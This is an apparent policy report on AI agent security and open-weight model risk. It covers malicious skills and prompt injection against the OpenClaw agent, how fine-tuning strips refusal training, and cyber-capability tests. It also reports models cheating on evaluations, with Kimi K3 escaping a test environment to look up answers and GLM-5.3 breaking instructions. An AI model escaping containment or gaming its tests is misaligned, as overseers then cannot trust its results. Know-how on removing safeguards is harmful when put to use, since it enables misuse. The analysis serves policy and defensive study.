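Suppose the government pays for maintenance instead. The repairs halve the chance of loss on every updated copy, and 80% of owners install the update. The average chance of loss falls from 10% to 6%.

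| What the government pays for | Exposed installations | Chance of loss | Expected yearly loss in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 5,000 more installations | 1,000 | 10% | 2,000,000 |
| Maintenance | 500 | 6% | 600,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 6% | 1,200,000 |

In this example, a government that pays for both still ends up with a larger loss than it started with. The new installations can still be worthwhile. Each one adds an expected loss of 200 yuan a year without maintenance, or 120 with it, so an agent that saves its owner 2,000 yuan a year is easily worth having. But the loss may fall on someone other than the owner. When an accountant's agent leaks clients' tax records, the clients bear much of the loss, and the accountant won't fully consider that when applying for a grant.

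The calculation holds the chance of loss constant as the number of machines grows, which favours installation subsidies. An attacker can reuse one attack on every similar machine, so preparing it becomes more worthwhile as the number of targets grows. If the extra installations raised the chance of loss from 10% to 12% for everybody, the figure in the second row would be 2.4 million yuan.

The formula also overstates the benefit of maintenance. Repairs to OpenClaw's code can't stop a model from treating an email as an instruction, or protect someone who installs a malicious skill, whether or not the machine is exposed. For losses from malicious skills, the second term would be the share of owners who install one, and the most useful spending would be on checking the registry.

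Repairs also protect owners abroad, so free-riding between governments is an obstacle here too. It is a larger obstacle for a city district than for a national body such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency.

### Do many eyes make open code safer?

Supporters of open source have long argued that open code is safer because anyone can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote the best-known version of this argument in the 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Steinberger likewise credits OpenClaw's openness for how quickly it became safer.

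The argument counts people who look, rather than people who could. Suppose each person who inspects a piece of code has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. If n people inspect it independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each inspector independently has a 2% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% with five inspectors and 87% with a hundred. Users who never read the code don't raise that chance. When OpenClaw had 200,000 stars on GitHub, the security company AISLE wrote that millions of people ran the program but very few had audited it. AISLE sells automated auditing, so it had an interest in saying this. But its system had found 15 of the 73 faults that OpenClaw had disclosed by then, which suggests there were few other inspectors.

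The XZ Utils case of 2024 is the best-known test of the argument. XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and won the trust of the volunteer who had maintained it largely alone. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given its maker access to a huge number of servers.

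Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then the bad version had reached some test releases of Linux, but few of the stable ones that companies use.

This case offers evidence for both sides. Freund, who didn't work for the project, could trace the delay to its cause because the code was available. With a closed program, an outsider might have reported a slow login and heard nothing more. But nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code, and Jia Tan had hidden part of it outside the files that people normally review. An open project also accepts help from strangers, which is how Jia Tan gained access. Paying a second maintainer might have helped more than having many more users who could read the code.

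AI has since made it possible to inspect more code. In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a programme that pairs security engineers with AI models to search important open-source projects for bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs in the first week, with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. It quotes a maintainer whose project had had a security audit the year before and whose code many people had already searched with AI. The programme still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days.

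In October, Anthropic's Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, according to *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). Some led to repairs in OpenSSH, the remote-login program that the XZ backdoor targeted. *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 21 years. Many people must have had the chance to see it in that time, which suggests that human inspectors tend to miss the same things and that the formula above is too optimistic in treating them as independent. Several copies of one AI model probably share blind spots as well.

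Attackers can run similar models on the same public code. They need only one unrepaired flaw, and they can use published repairs to work out where to look on machines whose owners haven't updated. Defenders benefit because one repair protects every updated copy. Whether openness helps on balance therefore depends increasingly on how fast maintainers repair faults and users install the repairs.

Maintainers are already short of time. The widely used tool curl stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many looked convincing but were worthless. The newer programmes try not to add to maintainers' workload. OpenAI has engineers check findings before maintainers see them, and Anthropic's free scanner sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report (Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

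AI companies are therefore paying for much of the search for vulnerabilities, and a government grant for more of it could fund work that would have happened anyway. Grants for people who review and apply the fixes look more useful, especially at small projects without corporate sponsors. OpenClaw needs this help less than most projects, since Tencent supplies full-time security maintainers and NVIDIA, Microsoft and GitHub have also helped.

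OpenClaw's own record doesn't settle the argument. The 535 published faults seem to reflect both bad code and thorough examination. Steinberger wrote that incoming reports had fallen significantly by the end of April as the program became harder to attack. Public interest in OpenClaw was falling too, which would also have reduced the number of people looking for faults.

### Security conditions a grant could carry

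A government that subsidises adoption can reduce the added risk by attaching conditions. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* recommends measures that a district could require: running the agent on a separate or virtual machine, giving its accounts only the permissions it needs, and allowing only skills that the organisation has checked. It also recommends deciding in advance which data the agent can reach, and reviewing its access like that of any other powerful account.

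Some grant conditions are easy to check. OpenClaw has one command that shows whether the sandbox is actually in use and another that checks the installation for unsafe settings, so a district could ask for both results before paying. The district could also scan grant-holders' internet addresses from outside, as Censys does, to find exposed control pages.

In the invented example above, a new user with a 10% chance of being exposed has an expected loss of 200 yuan a year. If a 100-yuan check reduced that chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 40 yuan. The check would therefore save 160 yuan in the first year, more than its cost.

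The evidence that such conditions work is mostly indirect. A sandbox without a network connection should limit what a malicious skill can send out, but that is an inference from its design, and a firm can turn the sandbox off after the grant arrives. Some firms will have good reason to, because an agent with no network connection can't do much of what they bought it for. A later spot check, with part of the grant held back until then, would catch more of these firms than a single test at the start.

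The surveys of skills give better guidance on what a condition should say. A rule requiring firms to use only registries with security scanning would be weak, because *MalSkills* found 262 malicious skills in such registries. Zenity Labs, the company behind the August report on copied skills, found that skills could turn malicious after people had adopted them, so a firm would need to approve a particular version and check any update before installing it. Wuxi's draft would restrict permissions and block access to sensitive folders. This approach is sounder, if anyone enforces it, because it would limit the damage from a malicious skill even if nobody spotted it.

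Maintenance grants could also carry conditions, such as an independent audit and a deadline for fixing serious faults. Turning the sandbox on by default might be the most valuable change to OpenClaw, and it might cost very little. Every new installation would then be safer from the start, including those no government had paid for. But the maintainers chose the current default because it suits one person using an agent at home, and a funder would have to persuade them to make that use less convenient.

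The scans and tests described here cannot link subsidies to incidents. An internet scan can show an address and often a software version, but not who paid for the installation. The controlled studies used the researchers' own agents. China's central government issued its warnings only days after the first district drafts, too early for any subsidised installation to have caused them.

A district could find out fairly easily. It already knows who received money, so it could use external scans to compare how often recipients and unsuccessful applicants had exposed machines, and require both groups to report thefts and leaks. Reports alone would be misleading, since a firm may hide a leak to protect its grant, but the scans don't rely on what firms disclose.

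## Capability and safeguard tests of open-weight models

Criminals can use agents as well as attack them, and open-weight models let them run agents that no company can monitor or switch off. Since 2025, developers and government institutes have tested how much these models could help an attacker, and whether safeguards applied before release still limit a model afterwards.

### Marginal risk in four steps

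Almost any capable tool could help a criminal, so that alone is a poor reason to withhold one. What matters is marginal risk, the extra risk compared with what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and other researchers set out a way to assess it in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its core is four steps:

1. Describe the threat precisely. "Hacking" is too vague to test, but "unskilled criminals break into small firms through known software flaws" is not.
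2. Find out what those criminals can already do with search engines, existing hacking tools and other models.
3. Find out how many of their attacks existing defences stop.
4. Estimate how many more attacks would succeed after the release.

Suppose 1,000 groups try this attack each year. With existing tools, 20% of them get it working, and defences stop 90% of the working attacks, which leaves 20 break-ins. If a new open-weight model raises the share of groups that succeed in getting the attack working to 26%, there are 26 break-ins, so the model's marginal risk is six break-ins a year. But if an earlier open-weight model had already raised that share to 25%, the new model would add only one break-in.

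This measure has a weakness, because six releases that each add one percentage point also take the total from 20 break-ins to 26, yet each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warned developers to also consider absolute risk for this reason.

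How safe an open release looks also depends on whether closed models are counted as something criminals already have. A closed model may be able to write an attack, but its developer can block the request and ban the customer. Treating the closed model's full ability as freely available therefore makes an open release look safer than it is.

For most of the public programmes described earlier, the marginal risk is probably close to zero. Attackers don't need the Allen Institute's tiny Olmicro models, for example, because far stronger ones are free to download. Estimating marginal risk matters much more for a government that wants to fund an open frontier model.

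### How to calculate a lag

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the days between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

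Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro, would give 52 days instead. Closed developers may also have reached the same score long before they released anything.

A lag in months also depends on how fast closed models are improving, so it can shrink while open models fall further behind in ability. If an open model is 8 points behind and closed models gain 2 points a month, the lag is four months. If the gap grows to 12 points but closed models start gaining 4 points a month, the lag is three months.

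Trend lines are even less reliable. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index until the lag reached zero. Dborin then weakened that prediction by repeating the exercise on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed at just under five months. On the predicted day, the lag was three months by Raschka's measure. Raschka used a different index from the same testing company, but the steady 18-benchmark average was clearly the better guide.

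### Four to seven months on cyber tasks

Hacking ability is more relevant to misuse than a general score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

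The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest require only a technical background, while the eight hardest usually require more than ten years of experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network has about 20 computers and involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model can get stuck on a step because of poor planning as well as poor hacking skills.

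In AISI's tests, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was considerably worse at the attack, but its low price means an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. The research institute Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index. Barry used only cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separated nine benchmarks with public questions from eight with private ones.

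| Source | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
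| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks is the most informative. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen, so an open model's short lag on a public benchmark may partly reflect training on similar questions. A government deciding whether an open model is dangerous should give more weight to private tests.

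The lag between open and closed models is also little help in predicting sudden jumps in ability. AISI recorded some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had ever seen in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, and it declined to predict whether open models would repeat them on the same schedule.

The first follow-up came within weeks, in July, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

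The gap was larger on a second test, based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. It still scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for the earlier stages of an attack.

The two institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests. That is the right way to compare ability, but the figures don't show how the publicly available versions compare. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

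### Why a short lag cuts both ways

If open models trail closed ones by only a few weeks, a new open release adds little to what the most capable models can already do. That is an argument for releasing it, at least where criminals can get past closed models' safeguards.

But a short lag also gives defenders less time. The first developer to build a model with a dangerous skill can share it with the people who maintain important software, so they can repair flaws before criminals have anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that the defenders it chose found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If a hospital takes five months to install such repairs, it finishes two months early when the lag is seven months, but is exposed for three months when the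 lag is two.

Repairs can temporarily make the problem worse, because attackers can learn from a published fix before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on six recent releases of the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The model produced working attacks from fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 of computing. Skilled people could already do this, so the marginal risk comes from the low price and from needing fewer of those people.

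Defenders can use the same models. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted there, Papadatos, replied that criminals adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, which suggests the balance depends on who is defending. A technology company can put a new model to work within days, while a hospital probably has to wait for a supplier to do it.

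### Why a trained refusal doesn't last

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it further after it has learned language and facts. This changes some of the model's parameters, which open-weight developers publish. Anyone who downloads them can train the model again, which can undo the refusal training. The knowledge needed to answer harmful requests usually stays in the model, so restoring access to it takes much less work than teaching it from scratch.

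Developers of closed models also train them to refuse some requests, but they can add separate programs that check requests and replies. These programs work only while the model stays on a server that the developer or a trusted host controls.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that further training could consistently undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps. A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters, and a few hundred is very few by the standards of model training.

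Further training can also weaken a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues applied one of the stronger methods, which scrambles a model's processing of a dangerous topic, and then trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to that topic. The protection quickly stopped working. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

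### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Testing whether a released model refuses requests is a poor measure of its risk if a determined user can remove the refusals. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues therefore built the most dangerous versions they could in biology and cybersecurity, which they did not release.

The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't afford to train such a model from scratch. They first found that they could remove almost all of the model's refusals without making it less capable. They then trained it to be better at each dangerous subject.

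In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The modified gpt-oss still scored lower than OpenAI's closed o3 model on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though usually by a small margin. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored level with o3 and about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1.

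The extra training hardly improved performance in cybersecurity. Every version scored below o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising ideas, and had little to do with hacking.

OpenAI's internal threshold for "High" risk in biology is a model that gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that level in both subjects. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. But they may have fallen short of the worst case, because they used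 fairly little data and simple tools.

The method remains more useful than the result. A year later, without any dangerous training, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack that AISI designed. The two organisations used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a finding that an open model from 2025 was safe to release provides almost no evidence about the safety of one from 2026.

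### The 2026 tests of GLM-5.3

Outsiders have done much of the later testing, after a model's release. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, and it compared a downloadable model with a service it can monitor. Even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse much more firmly, users could have removed the refusals. Weak safeguards still matter, because many would-be criminals don't know how to retrain a model or won't bother.

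Test scores can also overstate such models' skill, because the models sometimes cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills in October and found that it sometimes broke its instructions. Kimi K3 had cheated in August by getting out of a closed test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. But getting out of a closed environment is itself a hacking skill, so the cheating is not reassuring.

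These outside tests usually understate the worst case. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. An attacker who spent as much as the one OpenAI imagined could presumably get more out of GLM-5.3 than the published figures suggest.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary web text and scientific papers, and the others on the same material after filtering out documents related to biological threats.

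The filter's first stage flagged documents containing at least two words from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed the rest, more than 90% of the total. In the milder version, a small AI model then read some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

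The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

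However, this attack was cheap. One attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least 10,000 times as much. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but it might also be able to work out missing facts that a small one can't.

Filtering also fails when the prompt contains a passage with the missing information. The filtered models then answered well, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood such passages combined with further training. Agents can find these passages on the web, so filtering protects least in agents, where people increasingly use these models. But a person could also find the passages on the web without the model, which makes the marginal risk smaller.

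OpenAI had less success when it cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share in training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. The two studies are consistent if a model needs only a modest number of examples to learn a topic, since a developer would then have to remove nearly all of them to keep the model from learning it.

Data filtering is a weaker safeguard for fully open models, because a capable group can use the published training data to see what the filter removed and add it back.

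### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier, after noticing that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising during training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

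The company then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
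| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model is far better at this than the one AISI and CAISI had tested three months earlier.

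The most likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skills. A model that can read a large program, understand how it uses memory and write code to test an idea already has most of what it needs. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, were removing facts, which are either in the training data or not. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, where a developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming to make it much worse at hacking.

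Moonshot defended the release with a marginal-risk argument. It did not want an open model to extend what AI could do in hacking, and it judged K3.1 Pro less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own scores, DeepSeek's open model also did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on the test. These are fair points, but the closed models come with safeguards and monitoring. If each developer compares its model with the last open release, risk can keep rising in small steps, as in the earlier example.

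The comparison also leaves out what happens after release. A model with 81% of the skill and all of its programming ability may be easy to bring back to 90%, but the scores don't show how much training that would take. An experiment like O'Brien and colleagues' on the published weights would be more useful than another test of the unmodified model. Still, few developers publish results from the same test with and without a safeguard, and governments could reasonably ask for both sets of results as a condition of funding.

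### From test scores to actual harm

In the earlier example, the number of break-ins depended on how many groups tried, how many got an attack working and how many attacks the defences stopped. Laboratory tests measure only part of the second number. AISI's simulated networks have no one defending them, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. In biology, tests mostly consist of written questions, and good answers do not show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

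People do misuse open models, and the clearest documented cases involve images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that nearly 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse on a single forum broke UK law. Offenders could make them offline with freely downloadable image generators. The marginal risk of open release is plainly large here, because closed image services can block such requests and making similar pictures by hand takes skill and time.

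The evidence on language models is thinner. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that emails to government officials carried a program called LAMEHUG. The program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. A competent programmer could have written those commands in minutes, so Qwen probably added little. The program also ran Qwen through Hugging Face's online service rather than locally, which gave Hugging Face a chance to notice and block it.

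Reports can also overstate misuse. A month later, the security company ESET announced what looked like the first AI-driven ransomware, a program that ran the smaller gpt-oss model through Ollama. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

Misuse may be more common than the short list of known cases suggests. OpenAI can report criminals who use its closed models because it can see what they ask, but nobody else can see what a criminal asks a model running on a private computer. An investigator who finds a malicious program usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. LAMEHUG was an exception because its code contained the requests it sent to Qwen.

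## Stated positions: the arguments for and against open release

Test results have not settled whether developers should publish the weights of capable models. In 2026 the dispute came to centre on China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

A government can restrict what its developers publish, or restrict its companies' use of foreign models that are already public. In July 2026 US officials were discussing limits on the use of Chinese models, while many of the companies that objected defended open release in general, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

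### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the news unsettled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that a ban was meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep the American lead.

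A week later, on 24 July, NVIDIA and Microsoft led an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

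Reports differ on who signed because the list grew quickly. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon are not among them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and OpenClaw.

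Anthropic did not sign, and Axios called it the only frontier laboratory to decline. Anthropic published its reasons on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposed banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the US government to keep powerful chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A missing name doesn't always mean disagreement, since the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes even its training data, isn't on the August list either.

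The next day, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the automation of AI research. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so some people at a company that defended open weights were also worried about the pace of progress.

### Competition and lower prices

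The economic argument for open release runs as follows:

1. Any company can host a published model, so no host can charge much more than the model costs to run.
2. Developers of closed models then have to cut their prices or offer something better.
3. Cheaper AI benefits more people.
4. Governments should therefore let developers publish weights.

The letter's signatories hold this view. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor based one of its models on a version of Kimi. Amodei also accepts that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

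The best reply is that low prices may not last. Some critics of China in Washington fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on them. Published weights limit this danger, because customers can keep using the last free version. If Moonshot sold its next model only as a service, a customer who valued it at $10,000 a year more than the free one would pay at most that much extra. This protection weakens as the free version becomes outdated.

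Competition can also make developers less careful. A company with a free rival a few months behind has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and the employees who signed the July petition were worried about this pressure.

### Outside inspection

The signatories also apply the many-eyes argument for open-source software to AI models. They argue that because published weights let anyone look for faults, openness may be one of the most important routes to safe AI.

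Amodei replied that open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The comparison with software is indeed weak, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Repairs also work differently, because people who use a web browser want its security holes fixed, while a criminal whose copy of a model answers dangerous questions doesn't want to install a version that refuses.

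The argument for open release is stronger for research. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally or to test whether retraining removes its safeguards. They don't need everyone else to have the weights, so a developer could give them only to selected researchers. But the developer would then be choosing who examines its model.

### Users' control of their own systems

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Lawfare reported that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company in any country could download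 and run.

This episode is the best evidence for the argument from control. A supplier or its government can withdraw a hosted model without warning, but not a copy on the user's own computers. An organisation that cannot tolerate an interruption therefore needs open weights. A contract requiring a year's notice would protect it against a change in the supplier's plans, but not against an order like the one in June. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that open models are important for regulated work and for analysing sensitive data.

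Critics reply that having the weights gives a user less control than it seems to. The user also needs chips and skilled staff, and may not know what the developer trained the model to do. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, said that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own equipment. Thomson Reuters told its own news agency that it had substantially retrained Qwen before using it, but retraining may not remove a fault that nobody has found.

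Many organisations could get most of the benefit by using a closed model every day and keeping an open one in reserve. That gives them a reason to want good open models to exist, though not necessarily the most capable ones.

### Wider access for defenders

The signatories' security argument also has a few steps:

1. Attackers will use capable AI whatever the law says.
2. Defenders need models of similar ability to find and repair weaknesses first.
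3. Developers of closed models cannot identify every defender who needs one.
4. Wide release therefore helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

The letter states the first two premises but not the third, which the conclusion needs. If Anthropic or OpenAI could identify the defenders, it could give them a closed model and keep it from most criminals. That is realistic for the maintainers of a major operating system but much harder for thousands of small hospitals and town councils.

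Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years, so the attacker would finish first even if both sides received the same model on the same day. In computer security, by contrast, a programmer can sometimes write a fix within hours and send it to every user.

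A model's hacking skills could therefore be acceptable while its knowledge of biology makes it too dangerous to release. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how fast a hospital will install security patches, so judgements about defenders have to rely on other evidence.

### National influence

One argument for open release is that developers around the world build on the best free models, so the country that supplies those models gains customers and a say in technical standards. On this view, the United States should allow and encourage American open models, as the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended. Rio de Janeiro's city government, for example, built a model on Qwen, a Chinese open model from Alibaba, and published it two days after the order against Anthropic. It is unclear what influence Alibaba or the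 Chinese government gained over Rio.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a different argument, that the United States could more easily negotiate safety rules for open-weight models with China if it published frontier models too. Both countries would then give up something comparable by agreeing to the rules. If only China publishes such models, its government may see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. This is plausible, but the United States could also offer limits on its closed models, which are more capable and which China presumably cares about more.

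Hedlin also expects American developers to spread better safeguards through their releases. A safer American model would help people who would otherwise have adapted a riskier one without thinking about it, but it would not stop an attacker, who could keep using the riskier model. The larger benefit would come if Chinese developers copied the safeguards, which Hedlin compares to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

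### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument against open release is that nobody can withdraw published weights. A developer cannot foresee everything a model will do, or everything other people will add to it. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. A developer should therefore have stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a service.

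Amodei also points out that nobody can withdraw released weights, but he asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wants to judge from the results whether open ones are riskier. The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they deny that this justifies a ban. Their best argument is about marginal risk, since withholding a model prevents little if anyone can already download an equally capable one. That argument doesn't apply to the first release of a model with a new and dangerous ability, which is when being unable to recall it matters most.

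### Monitoring and removable safeguards

Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open one cannot watch for misuse or stop others from training away the model's refusals. Its promises about the model's behaviour therefore hold only until someone changes the model. Amodei writes that open models are very hard to monitor or fit with guardrails, and Hedlin adds that users can often remove the safeguards easily. The tests of GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss support these claims.

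Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Commerce Department's order concerned a suspected weakness in a closed model, although Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Unlike a developer that has openly released its model, Anthropic could take the model offline while it dealt with the problem.

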